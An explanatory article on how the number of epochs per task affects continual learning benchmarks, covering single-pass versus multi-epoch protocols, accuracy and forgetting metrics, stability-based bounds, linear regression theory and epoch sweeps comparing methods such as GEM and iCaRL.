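# How repeated access to task data changes scores on continual learning benchmarks

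## Tasks, epochs and streams, and how accuracy and forgetting are measured

Continual learning is the branch of machine learning in which one model learns from a sequence of datasets instead of a single fixed one. It is needed for a photo-sorting program that has to add new categories every month, or a robot that encounters new objects as it moves between buildings. The central difficulty is catastrophic forgetting: when a neural network trains on new data, the updates overwrite weights that stored what it learned earlier, and its accuracy on the older data drops, sometimes to zero. Retraining from scratch on all the data collected so far would avoid this, but it requires storage and computing time, and sometimes the old data no longer exist.

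Most benchmarks that researchers use to compare remedies for forgetting keep a whole block of data available while the model trains on it. The model goes over the block many times, often for 50 or 100 full passes, or epochs. Much real data, such as a camera feed or a stream of user requests, arrives only once. A score obtained with 50 or 100 epochs on each block may therefore not show how well a model would learn if it received each example only once.

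### Tasks and test conditions

Benchmark designers usually make the sequence of tasks by dividing the classes of an ordinary image-classification dataset into blocks. Each block is a task, and the model may use its training data only until the next task begins. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) splits CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, into five tasks of two classes, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, into ten tasks of 20. CIFAR-100 has no single standard split. *iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016) adds its 100 classes in batches of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 and averages the results over ten class orders, while much of the later single-pass work uses 20 tasks of five classes.

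The difficulty of such a sequence depends heavily on what the model receives at test time. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) distinguishes three cases. In task-incremental learning, the model is told which task each test example comes from, so it can keep a separate output layer (a "head") for each task and choose only among that task's classes. In class-incremental learning, the model isn't told the task and must choose among all the classes it has met so far. In domain-incremental learning, the classes stay the same but the inputs look different from task to task, for instance because they have been rotated. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) illustrates the first two cases with handwritten digits learned in pairs. The task-incremental model decides whether an image shows a zero or a one, while the class-incremental model picks from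 all ten digits. Knowing the task can make the problem much easier. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) points out that if a task had only one class, the task identity alone would determine the answer.

Buzzega and colleagues trained a network on the five CIFAR-10 tasks in order, with no protection against forgetting. It ended with 61.0% accuracy in the task-incremental test, where guessing between two classes gives 50%. In the class-incremental test it ended with 19.6%, while the same architecture reached 92.2% when it trained on all of CIFAR-10 at once. The 19.6% is almost exactly what a model scores if it gets the last two classes right and the other eight wrong. Rebuffi and colleagues saw the same thing on CIFAR-100, where their unprotected network assigned every test image to a class from the last batch.

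### Two ways of feeding in the data

Under the multi-epoch protocol, which the literature also calls offline, the whole dataset of the current task is on hand. De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues (2019), in *A continual learning survey*, describe the routine: the model runs over the task's data for many epochs, in a fresh random order each time, until training converges, and then the next task begins. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LibContinual*, a software library for comparing continual learning methods, write it as a single rule. If $D_t$ is the dataset of task $t$ and $\theta_{t-1}$ are the model's weights after the previous task, then

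$$\theta_t = \mathrm{Train}(\theta_{t-1}, D_t).$$

Nothing in the rule limits how long "Train" may run. Under the single-pass protocol, or online protocol, the same data arrive as a series of small batches $B_{t,1}, B_{t,2}, \dots$, typically of 10 examples, and the model updates on each batch as it comes:

$$\theta_{t,k} = \mathrm{Update}(\theta_{t,k-1}, B_{t,k}).$$

Each batch is no longer available once the next one arrives. In LibContinual, switching between the two protocols requires changing two settings, the number of epochs and the batch size.

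Those two settings differ greatly in the amount of training. Rebuffi and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 for 70 epochs per step, in batches of 128 images. A step with ten new classes has 5,000 new images, so the network makes more than 2,700 updates before the next step, and each image contributes to 70 of them. One pass over the same images in batches of ten gives 500 updates, and each image contributes to one.

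Buzzega and colleagues were interested in streams, and found one epoch sufficient for simple digit images. They still trained for 50 epochs per task on CIFAR-10 and 100 on Tiny ImageNet, arguing that when a model cannot fit even one task properly, its poor score may come from underfitting (too little training) rather than forgetting. Li and colleagues argue that a benchmark that assumes unlimited access to data hides how quickly a method learns. They point out that robots and edge devices must often process sensor data immediately, and that privacy rules may forbid keeping what users send.

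The single-pass rule also allows some repeated access to data. *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (Mai, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines the setting so that the algorithm receives each incoming batch once but may keep some examples in memory and reuse them any number of times. This memory is usually a replay buffer, a small store of past examples that the learner mixes into later training. The rule does not specify how many updates the learner may make on the current batch.

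### The methods that recur

A handful of methods appear in nearly every comparison, and several of them quietly assume one protocol or the other.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates how important each weight was to earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. In its original form, it computes these importances in an extra pass over each task's data after training. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) stores no old examples. Before training on a new task, it records the existing model's outputs on the new images, and during training it keeps the model's outputs close to the recorded ones, a technique called distillation. Both methods therefore require a point at which a task starts or ends and its data are available.

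iCaRL, from Rebuffi and colleagues, combines distillation with a store of up to 2,000 images on CIFAR-100. It classifies a new image by finding the class whose stored examples have the nearest average in the network's feature space. To choose the examples it computes the mean of each class over all its training images, which again presupposes the full task dataset. Rebuffi and colleagues require that a class-incremental method be trainable "from a stream of data", but in their experiments the stream stands still for 70 epochs at each step.

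Experience replay (ER) is simpler and suits a stream. In *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019) add ten random examples from the replay buffer to each batch of ten new ones and make one update on all twenty. In their single-pass, task-incremental test on CIFAR-100, a buffer with one example per class raised accuracy by about 15 points over methods without a memory. Dark Experience Replay (DER), a variant from Buzzega and colleagues, stores the network's raw output scores with each example and trains the model to reproduce them; its extension DER++ also uses the true labels. DER fills the buffer by reservoir sampling, which gives every example in the stream an equal chance of a place without knowing how long the stream will be. Another variant, ER-ACE, computes the loss on new examples over only the classes in the incoming batch, so that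 training on them does not push down the scores of older classes. The loss on replayed examples covers all classes.

Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM) also stores old examples but uses them to constrain each update. It checks whether the step would raise the loss on the stored examples of any earlier task, and if so, it substitutes the closest step that would not. Averaged GEM (A-GEM) replaces the separate checks with one check against a random sample from the whole memory, which makes it about 100 times faster.

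Prompt methods are a newer family that includes L2P, DualPrompt and CODA-Prompt. They start from a model pre-trained on a large dataset, freeze it, and train only a few extra input vectors ("prompts") that steer its output. Before the first task begins, the model has already learned most of the image features these methods need.

### How single-pass testing began

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) introduced GEM and a new way of testing in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. They observed that most work on task sequences used a few tasks with many examples each, made several passes over every task, and reported only average performance. They wanted something closer to how people learn, since people "seldom observe the same example twice". Their benchmarks had 20 tasks, each with 1,000 digit images or 2,500 CIFAR-100 images, and the model received each image once, in batches of ten.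 They told the model which task each image came from, and on CIFAR-100 the network had a separate classifier for every task. In that respect, these first single-pass benchmarks were easier than the class-incremental streams that became common around 2020.

A year later, in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018) pointed out that tuning also gives methods repeated access to task data. The usual practice was to run the entire task sequence many times with different values for settings such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty, and keep the best. Even a method that trains in one pass therefore benefited from many. Their protocol allows any number of passes over three tasks set aside for tuning, and reports results only on the other 17, each of which the model passes through once.

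Under these rules some established methods looked weak. On the CIFAR-100 sequence, EWC finished with 42.4% average accuracy, about the same as the 42.9% of a network with no protection against forgetting, while A-GEM reached 62.3%. But on a benchmark of digit images with scrambled pixels, EWC reached 68.3%, against 47.9% for the unprotected network. Each task in that benchmark gave the model 5,500 updates in its single pass, compared with 250 for a CIFAR-100 task, so a one-pass limit does not by itself determine how much training a model gets.

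Later work that adopted the stricter protocol includes the 2019 experience replay study and Mai and colleagues' survey, which also adopted the separate tuning tasks. Most researchers continued to train for many epochs. De Lange and colleagues limited their large comparison to offline training, and Buzzega and colleagues chose 50 and 100 epochs although they knew about the stricter protocol. In July 2026, *Lifelong Representations* (2026), a survey of continual learning from unlabelled images, still described offline training as the standard protocol, used by most methods. Li and colleagues consider offline training an unexamined assumption. When they retested existing methods with one pass over the data, those that start from an untrained network did very badly. Some recent work uses both protocols. For example, *CaLLM* (2026), a method for adapting language models to new tasks, was tested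 on complete task datasets and on a single-pass stream.

### Accuracy, forgetting and a worked example

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also supplied the bookkeeping that nearly everyone now uses. After the model finishes each task, the experimenter tests it on every task and enters the results in a matrix, where $a_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. With $T$ tasks in all, average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

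$$A_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{T,j}.$$

Rebuffi and colleagues proposed a different single number, average incremental accuracy. It takes the average accuracy over the tasks so far, $A_i$, at every step and then averages those:

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} A_i.$$

The second is usually higher because it includes the early steps, when the model has few classes to confuse. LibContinual names these measures differently. Its "Average Accuracy" is average incremental accuracy, and its "Last Accuracy" is what others call average accuracy.

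Forgetting has two common measures. Backward transfer, from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, compares the final accuracy on each task with the accuracy just after the model learned it:

$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(a_{T,j} - a_{j,j}\right).$$

A negative value means that later training did damage, and a positive one that it helped. The forgetting measure in the *Riemannian Walk* paper reverses the sign and starts from the best accuracy the model had on the task at any earlier point:

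$$F_T = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{l<T} a_{l,j} - a_{T,j}\right).$$

Chaudhry and colleagues justify the change with an example in which accuracy on the first of four tasks is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after each successive task. Backward transfer shows a loss of 0.2, while their measure gives 0.3 because it also counts the loss of the 0.1 gained during the second task. The two measures agree whenever accuracy on a task peaks right after the model has trained on it.

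Streams allow finer measurements. The A-GEM paper adds the learning curve area, the mean accuracy on a task over its first few batches, which is higher for models that learn quickly. In its online test, CaLLM is scored on each incoming chunk of data before training on it, and the reported figure is a running average of those scores.

An invented example with three tasks shows why none of these numbers is enough on its own. Suppose the same model is trained on the tasks in sequence twice, once with many epochs per task and once with a single pass. Its test accuracies, in per cent, are as follows.

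| After training on | Many epochs: task 1 | task 2 | task 3 | One pass: task 1 | task 2 | task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 80 | | | 45 | | |
| Task 2 | 60 | 80 | | 42 | 45 | |
| Task 3 | 50 | 60 | 80 | 38 | 40 | 45 |

With many epochs, average accuracy is (50 + 60 + 80) / 3 = 63.3. The model lost 30 points on task 1 and 20 on task 2, so forgetting is 25 and backward transfer is −25. With one pass, average accuracy is 41, the losses are 7 and 5 points, and forgetting is 6. Average incremental accuracy is 71.1 with many epochs and 43.2 with one pass, so confusing it with average accuracy could overstate the many-epoch model's score by almost eight points.

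The single-pass model has a much lower forgetting score. It also loses a smaller share of its original accuracy on the first two tasks, about 13% against 31% for the other model. But its final accuracy is lower on all three tasks. It had little accuracy to lose, and a model that learned nothing would show no forgetting.

The definitions themselves allow a cleaner accounting. Average accuracy equals the mean accuracy just after learning, plus backward transfer scaled by the share of tasks that had time to suffer:

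$$A_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{j,j} + \frac{T-1}{T}\,\mathrm{BWT}.$$

For the first model this is 80 − 16.7 = 63.3, and for the second it is 45 − 4 = 41. Moving from many epochs to one pass lowers initial accuracy by 35 points and later loss by 12.7 points, which leaves the single-pass model 22.3 points behind. With other numbers, the reduction in later loss could exceed the drop in initial accuracy, so a change of protocol can in principle raise or lower the score.

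A model can have low accuracy on a task it has just learned for reasons other than too little training. In a class-incremental test, the new classes must also compete with all the old ones. In a single pass, the model can lose what it learned from a task's first batches while it trains on the last, which Li and colleagues call intra-task forgetting. Alongside forgetting, Chaudhry and colleagues measure failure to learn a new task, which they call intransigence. It is the accuracy on that task of a reference model trained on all the data so far, minus the continual learner's accuracy just after learning the task. If a reference model scored 85 on task 3 in the example, intransigence there would be 5 points with many epochs and 40 with one pass.

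## Theory of how training length per task affects forgetting

The accuracies in the three-task example are invented, but actual gradient updates can produce the same pattern, in which more training per task increases forgetting and still improves the final model. A linear regression with two weights is small enough to check by hand.

### Two tasks worked by hand

The model has weights $w = (w_1, w_2)$ and predicts $x \cdot w$ for an input $x$. Each task has a single example. Task 1 has input $(1, 0)$ and target 1, so any weights with $w_1 = 1$ solve it. Task 2 has input $(0.6, 0.8)$ and target 0. The weights $(1, -0.75)$ solve both, so the tasks do not contradict each other. Training starts at $(0, 0)$ and uses gradient descent with step size 0.5 on half the squared error:

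$$w \leftarrow w - 0.5\,(x \cdot w - y)\,x.$$

Both inputs have length 1, so every step halves the error of the prediction for the current example.

With one step per task, the model first moves to $(0.5, 0)$, where the squared error on task 1 is 0.25. Its prediction for task 2 is then 0.3, and the step on task 2 moves the model to $(0.41, -0.12)$. This raises the squared error on task 1 to $(0.41 - 1)^2 = 0.348$, so forgetting, measured here as the rise in squared error, is 0.098. The final squared error on task 2 is 0.0225, and the mean over both tasks is 0.185.

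Training to convergence on task 1 moves the weights to $(1, 0)$ and leaves no error. The model then predicts 0.6 for task 2, and fully correcting this moves the weights to $(0.64, -0.48)$. Task 2 now has no error, and task 1 has an error of $(0.64 - 1)^2 = 0.130$, all of it from forgetting. The mean final error is 0.065, about a third of the mean with one step.

| Steps per task | Final weights | Task 1 error after task 1 | Task 1 error at the end | Forgetting | Mean final error |
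|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.41, −0.12) | 0.250 | 0.348 | 0.098 | 0.185 |
| 2 | (0.55, −0.27) | 0.063 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 0.109 |
| 3 | (0.60, −0.37) | 0.016 | 0.161 | 0.145 | 0.082 |
| 5 | (0.63, −0.45) | 0.001 | 0.136 | 0.135 | 0.068 |
| To convergence | (0.64, −0.48) | 0 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.065 |

The mean final error falls with every extra step, but even in this two-weight model, forgetting peaks at three steps and then declines a little. If $e$ is the prediction error left on task 1 when its training stops, and $\delta$ is the further error that task 2 adds, forgetting is $(e + \delta)^2 - e^2 = 2e\delta + \delta^2$. Longer training raises $\delta$ from 0.09 to 0.36, because the model has moved further in a direction that task 2 must then undo. It also shrinks $e$ from 0.5 to zero, and the same $\delta$ adds less squared error when $e$ is smaller.

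### Bounds from algorithmic stability

Neural networks are too complicated for this kind of calculation, but *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much they forget when trained with stochastic gradient descent. The bound doesn't assume a particular architecture. The learner makes $N$ updates on each of $T$ tasks, and each update uses one of the task's $n$ training examples, drawn at random with replacement.

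They define forgetting as the rise in test loss on an earlier task, in expectation over the random data and updates, and average it over the earlier tasks. Let $w_i$ be the weights after task $i$ and $w_T$ the weights at the end, and write $R_{D_i}$ for the loss on the whole distribution of task $i$ and $R_{S_i}$ for the loss on its training set. The rise in test loss then splits into three parts:

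$$R_{D_i}(w_T) - R_{D_i}(w_i) = \big[R_{D_i}(w_T) - R_{S_i}(w_T)\big] + \big[R_{S_i}(w_T) - R_{S_i}(w_i)\big] + \big[R_{S_i}(w_i) - R_{D_i}(w_i)\big].$$

The first bracket is the cross-task generalization gap, which is how much worse the final model does on unseen examples of task $i$ than on that task's training examples. The middle bracket is empirical forgetting, the rise in loss on the training examples of task $i$. The last bracket is the intra-task generalization gap, which is the same gap as the first but measured right after training on task $i$ and with the sign reversed. In the regression above, each task has one example and no separate test data, so all the forgetting is empirical.

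Zheng and colleagues use algorithmic stability to bound the two gaps. A training procedure is $\epsilon$-uniformly stable if training on two datasets that differ in a single example, with the same starting weights and random draws, produces models whose losses on any test example differ by at most $\epsilon$ in expectation. The expected gap between training and test loss is then also at most $\epsilon$. Zheng and colleagues extend this idea to a sequence of $T$ tasks by changing one example in task $i$ and comparing the two models either right after that task or after all $T$ tasks.

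For a convex loss and a small constant learning rate $c$, the proof is short. Let $L$ be the most the loss can change per unit of movement in the weights. At each update, both runs draw the same position in the dataset. With probability $1 - 1/n$, it holds an example that the two datasets share, and an update on a shared example cannot push the two models further apart when the loss is convex and smooth. With probability $1/n$ it holds the example that differs, and the models separate by at most $2cL$. After $N$ updates, the expected distance between them is at most $2cLN/n$, so their losses differ by at most

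$$\epsilon \le \frac{2cL^2N}{n}.$$

The two runs train on identical data in later tasks, so the distance does not grow further. The same bound therefore holds for the cross-task gap at the end of the sequence, however many tasks come in between.

With one example per update, $E$ epochs make $N = E \cdot n$ updates, so the bound on each gap becomes $2cL^2E$. The dataset size cancels out, and the bound for 50 epochs is 50 times the bound for one. If $L = 1$ and $c = 0.1$, the bound is $0.2E$. If the loss also lies between 0 and 1, no gap can exceed 1, so the bound adds no constraint from five epochs onwards.

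An "epoch" of $n$ random draws misses about 37% of the examples on average and repeats others, so it is not quite a single pass over a stream. A strict single pass uses the differing example exactly once, so the same argument also gives $2cL^2$.

The bound is looser than it looks because it adds the two gaps. Right after training, a model usually has a lower loss on its training examples than on new ones, so the intra-task gap in the three-part split is usually negative and cancels some of the cross-task gap. The proof loses this cancellation by replacing both gaps with their largest possible sizes. If a model overfits task 1 equally at the start and end of the sequence, the two gaps cancel and add nothing to forgetting, but the bound still counts both.

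### Empirical forgetting and the learning rate

For empirical forgetting, Zheng and colleagues follow the old task's training loss through every later update. When the model takes a step on a new task, the loss on the old one changes mainly according to whether the two gradients point the same way. The sum of these effects is the cumulative gradient alignment:

$$G_{T,i} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{\tau>i}\,\sum_{t}\,\eta_{\tau,t}\; g_i(w_{\tau,t})\cdot g_\tau(w_{\tau,t}),$$

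where $w_{\tau,t}$ and $\eta_{\tau,t}$ are the weights and the learning rate at step $t$ of a later task $\tau$, $g_i$ and $g_\tau$ are the gradients of the training loss on the old task and the new one, and the dot denotes their inner product. A positive sum means that training on later tasks mostly helped task $i$, and a negative sum means that it mostly interfered. There is also a second-order term, because a step of finite size can overshoot even when its direction is good. With a constant learning rate,

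$$\text{empirical forgetting} \le -G_{T,i} + \frac{\beta c^2 L^2}{2}\,N\,(T-i),$$

where $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient itself can change. This result does not need the loss to be convex.

In the one-step regression, the model still has some task 1 error after its step on task 1, and the task 1 gradient points against the task 2 gradient. The opposing gradients account for 0.090 of the 0.098 in forgetting, and the remaining 0.008 is second-order. GEM and A-GEM act on the alignment term by blocking updates that would raise the loss on stored examples.

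Averaging over tasks and adding the two gaps gives the full bound for convex losses and a constant rate:

$$F_T \le -\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1} G_{T,i} + \frac{\beta c^2L^2NT}{4} + \frac{4cL^2N}{n}.$$

Both explicit terms are proportional to the number of updates, and so to the number of epochs. The alignment term is also a sum over all updates, but its sign depends on the tasks, so longer training may increase or decrease it.

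Most of this dependence on $N$ comes from holding the learning rate constant. Zheng and colleagues also analyse two decaying learning-rate schedules. One restarts at every task, with a rate of $c/(t+1)$ at step $t$. The other keeps decaying across task boundaries. The bounds for convex losses are as follows.

| Learning rate | Each generalization gap | Second-order part of empirical forgetting |
|---|---|---|
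| Constant | $2cL^2N/n$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}\beta c^2L^2\,N(T-i)$ |
| Decay restarting at each task | $2cL^2\ln(eN)/n$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}\beta c^2L^2\,(2-1/N)(T-i)$ |
| Decay continuing across tasks | $\tfrac{2cL^2}{n}\ln\!\big(1+\tfrac{1}{i-1}\big)$ for $i>1$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}\beta c^2L^2\,\big(\tfrac{1}{iN}-\tfrac{1}{TN}\big)$ |

On a task with 5,000 images, going from one epoch to 50 raises the gap bound 50-fold if the learning rate is constant. If the learning rate decays and the decay restarts at each task, the bound rises by a factor of about 1.4. If the decay continues across tasks, the bound does not depend on $N$ except for the first task, and the second-order term shrinks as $N$ grows.

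The gap results are weaker for non-convex losses, which include those of neural networks. Two models that differ slightly can drift apart even when trained on identical data, so a difference from task 1 may grow during later tasks. With restarting decay, the difference can grow by a factor of up to $(eN)^{c\beta(T-i)}$, which increases steeply with both training length and the number of tasks that follow. With continuing decay, the factor is at most $(T/i)^{c\beta}$, regardless of $N$. For a non-convex loss and a constant learning rate, Zheng and colleagues bound empirical forgetting but not the gaps. The result that the bound grows in proportion to the number of epochs is therefore proved only for convex losses.

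These are all upper bounds, and an upper bound can rise while the quantity it bounds falls. In the regression, forgetting falls from 0.145 at three steps to 0.130 at convergence, while any term proportional to $N$ keeps growing. The bounds also rest on strong assumptions. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the assumed limits on how fast the loss and its gradient can change may be restrictive in practice.

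The bounds also do not predict accuracy. A learning rate close to zero makes every explicit term small, but the model hardly learns anything. When Zheng and colleagues compared plain training, GEM and A-GEM on CIFAR-100 under continuing decay, all three had backward transfer close to zero and similarly low accuracy. In their experiments, training for fewer epochs tended to reduce forgetting without necessarily raising accuracy.

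### Exact results for linear regression

In linear regression, theorists can often calculate the final error or prove how fast it must fall, which lets them study how much training per task is best. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) analyses training to convergence on each task. It assumes that the model has more weights than a single task can determine, and that one set of weights solves every task exactly. Gradient descent then ends at the current task's solution nearest to the starting weights, so learning a task projects the weights onto the set of its solutions. The step from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.64, -0.48)$ in the example is such a projection.

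A projection never moves the weights further from the common solution. In the example, the distance to $(1, -0.75)$ drops from 1.25 at the start to 0.75 after task 1 and 0.45 after task 2. Forgetting still occurs because the weights can move closer to the common solution while leaving the set of weights that solve task 1.

Evron and colleagues define forgetting as the average final loss over all the tasks seen, which is 0.065 in the example, not 0.130. They prove that if the common solution has length at most 1, forgetting after seeing two tasks once each is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\cos^2\theta\,(1-\cos^2\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the tasks' data directions. If each task has several directions, $\theta$ is the angle between them that gives the largest bound. Tasks with identical or perpendicular data cause no forgetting, and the bound is largest at 45 degrees. With many tasks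 seen once each, forgetting can be much larger. They construct a sequence in which neighbouring tasks are similar, so the model makes little progress towards the common solution, but the last task is nearly perpendicular to most of the earlier ones. As the number of tasks grows, the average loss approaches 1, the highest loss an untrained model could have under their scaling.

This analysis covers only training to convergence, the limit of infinitely many epochs, so it cannot show whether stopping earlier would be better. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (Levinstein, Attia and colleagues, 2025) compares the two for tasks drawn at random from a pool, again assuming that some set of weights fits every task exactly. If the model trains to convergence on each task, the best known guarantee that does not depend on the number of weights has the loss falling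 as $1/k^{1/4}$ after $k$ tasks. With a well-chosen fixed number of gradient steps per task, the guarantee improves to $\log k / k$. If the number of steps instead decreases from task to task, it improves to $1/k$, the best worst-case rate any method can achieve.

The step counts in these results are deliberately too small for training to converge. With 100 tasks and a step size of $0.001/R^2$, where $R$ measures the scale of the data, the declining schedule allows about 231 steps on the first task and about five on the last. Even 231 steps remove only about a fifth of the error in the direction where the data are strongest. Levinstein and colleagues note that it remains open whether training to convergence could achieve the same rate, so the advantage of stopping early is in what they can prove. They also note that without convergence, the usual forgetting measure can turn negative because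 training on later tasks may reduce the loss on earlier ones, so they use the average loss on all tasks seen instead.

*Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (Karpel and Soudry, 2026) gives exact values for the test loss instead of worst-case bounds. It assumes random inputs and lets the number of examples and the number of weights grow together. If all tasks share one solution and the labels contain no noise, the best number of steps per task is unlimited. In the hand example, too, the mean error falls with every step. This does not contradict the result of Levinstein and colleagues, which covers the worst possible data, because such data do not occur with random inputs.

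A limit on training appears when the labels are noisy or the tasks have somewhat different solutions. One weight is enough to see why. Suppose the true weight is 1, the model starts at 0, and every task supplies one noisy measurement of the weight with variance 0.25. A model that trains to convergence on each task ends up equal to the last measurement, with an expected squared error of 0.25 however many tasks came before. If training instead closes only a share $s$ of the distance to each measurement, the model averages over many of them, though it also keeps some of its starting error. For $T$ tasks and small $s$, the expected error is roughly

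$$\frac{0.25\,s}{2} + e^{-2sT},$$

which is lowest at $s = \ln(16T)/(2T)$. That is about 0.25 for ten tasks and 0.04 for 100, and the resulting errors are about 0.039 and 0.005. The more tasks there are, the less the model should train on each.

Karpel and Soudry prove the same scaling for their high-dimensional model. With $N$ steps per task, the best step size shrinks in proportion to $\ln T/(NT)$, so doubling the number of steps halves the best step size. In a test on handwritten digits with noisy labels, the best step size for a small neural network trained for ten steps per task followed the $\ln T/T$ part of the rule. However, when the tasks vary in a regular cycle and the model is tested on the current phase of the cycle, the best step size no longer shrinks towards zero.

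Whether long training hurts also depends on what the final model is for. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillotta, Samiei et al., 2026) scores a learner on its errors while it is learning, without testing it again on old tasks. The paper compares a learner that replays all past data with one that starts afresh at each task, giving both the same amount of computation. If the old data pull the replaying learner away from the current task's best solution, there is a critical task duration. On shorter tasks the replaying learner does better because old knowledge gives it a head start, but on longer ones the fresh learner has time to catch up and overtake it. The tasks differ in length, not in the number of passes over a fixed dataset, so this question is related to the effect of epochs but not the same.

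### Passes over the whole sequence

Some theory papers use "pass" to mean a repeat of the whole task sequence in the same order, rather than an epoch. In the regression, extra steps within each task can lower the mean error to 0.065 at best. If the model returns to task 1 after task 2 and then repeats task 2, training to convergence each time, it ends at $(0.87, -0.65)$ and the mean error drops to 0.008.

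Evron and colleagues prove that this benefit holds generally in their setting. When $T$ tasks recur in a fixed cycle, the average loss after $k$ task visits is at most $T^2/\sqrt{k}$, once training has run for more than $T$ cycles. When tasks come in random order, the expected loss is at most $9d/k$, where $d$ is the number of weights. Both bounds go to zero as $k$ grows, but there is no such guarantee when each task is visited only once.

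In *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022) study how much memory a learner needs to go through $k$ classification tasks in sequence and finish with an error of at most $\epsilon$ on every task. They assume that one rule from a known class could solve all the tasks perfectly. Let $d$ now be the VC dimension of that class, a standard measure of how rich it is, and $b$ the number of bits needed to store one example. They prove that for some classes, a learner that goes through the sequence once needs memory proportional to $kdb/\epsilon$. That is about enough to store the examples needed to learn each task separately, so the learner saves no memory by handling the tasks together.

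With $c$ passes over the sequence, the memory requirement falls to about $(k/\epsilon)^{2/c}\,db$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For ten tasks and a permitted error of 10%, $k/\epsilon$ is 100. The factor $(k/\epsilon)^{2/c}$ is then 10 with four passes, and around 19 passes bring the memory close to what a single task needs. In each pass, the algorithm gives more weight to the examples it misclassified in earlier passes, and it combines several classifiers at the end. A learner that must finish with a single rule from the original class cannot save nearly as much memory.

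In this model, a learner makes one pass by visiting each task in the sequence once. It may draw as many samples as it likes from the current task, so 100 epochs on each task still count as one pass. The memory requirement therefore applies to multi-epoch training as well as to streams that show each example once, and extra epochs cannot remove it. Returning to earlier tasks can remove it, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that replay may be the most promising existing approach.

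## Experiments that vary the number of epochs per task

The bounds in the previous section grow with the number of updates per task, but they don't measure forgetting or final accuracy in real networks. Researchers measure these with epoch sweeps, in which they train the same network on the same task sequence several times and change only the number of epochs per task. Few such sweeps exist, and some start at 10 or 20 epochs, so they leave out the single pass that a data stream allows.

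### Sweeps from 2019 to 2022

*Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) introduced OGD, which stores the gradient of the network's output for a sample of old examples. Each gradient is the direction in which a change of weights alters the prediction most. OGD then removes the part of every later update that lies along these stored directions. The paper compared OGD with A-GEM, EWC and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which has no protection against forgetting.

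Farajtabar and colleagues used permuted MNIST, a sequence of tasks made by scrambling the pixels of digit images. In the main experiments, they trained the network for five epochs per task, which was enough to reach 93% on ordinary digits. After five tasks, accuracy on the first was 85.5% with A-GEM, 79.5% with OGD, 64.5% with EWC and 60.6% with SGD. For the sweep, they trained on two tasks for 20, 40, 80 or 120 epochs each, then measured accuracy on task 1. OGD and A-GEM maintained their accuracy as the number of epochs grew, while SGD and EWC first improved and then declined.

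Farajtabar and colleagues write that the relative performance of the methods stays identical with more epochs. Their order may stay the same, but SGD and EWC decline, which changes how large the advantage of the other two methods looks. The sweep covers only two easy tasks and starts at a number of epochs well beyond what the network needs to learn them. Accuracy on task 1 alone also cannot show whether a method protected the old task at the expense of the new one.

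De Lange and colleagues varied the number of epochs per task and included a single-epoch run. They trained GEM and iCaRL on Tiny ImageNet, split into ten tasks of 20 classes with 8,000 training images each, in the task-incremental setting. Each method had a memory of either 4,500 or 9,000 images. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with forgetting in brackets. The gap is iCaRL's accuracy minus GEM's.

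| Epochs per task | GEM, 4,500 images | iCaRL, 4,500 images | Gap | GEM, 9,000 images | iCaRL, 9,000 images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.05 (4.04) | 41.18 (−1.02) | 6.1 | 38.23 (5.00) | 41.05 (−0.68) | 2.8 |
| 5 | 42.05 (6.40) | 46.97 (−1.95) | 4.9 | 43.85 (4.42) | 47.89 (−2.57) | 4.0 |
| 10 | 38.09 (10.05) | 46.82 (−1.78) | 8.7 | 43.19 (7.12) | 47.55 (−2.06) | 4.4 |
| Up to 20 | 40.54 (9.08) | 47.44 (−1.23) | 6.9 | 34.79 (12.07) | 48.78 (−2.12) | 14.0 |
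| Up to 30 | 38.87 (9.28) | 47.43 (−1.88) | 8.6 | 29.11 (13.33) | 49.27 (−2.58) | 20.2 |
| Up to 50 | 32.47 (12.50) | 47.22 (−1.43) | 14.8 | 38.89 (9.70) | 46.09 (−1.01) | 7.2 |
| Up to 70 | 25.83 (14.67) | 47.27 (−1.11) | 21.4 | 40.65 (7.17) | 48.76 (−1.76) | 8.1 |

iCaRL is ahead in every row, so the epoch count never reverses the ranking. It does decide how much better iCaRL looks. With the smaller memory, the lead is 5 points at five epochs and 21 points at up to 70. iCaRL gains about 6 points between one epoch and five and then barely changes, whereas GEM peaks at five epochs and falls by 16 points. GEM's inventors introduced it on single-pass benchmarks, and a comparison at 50 or 70 epochs tests it far from those conditions.

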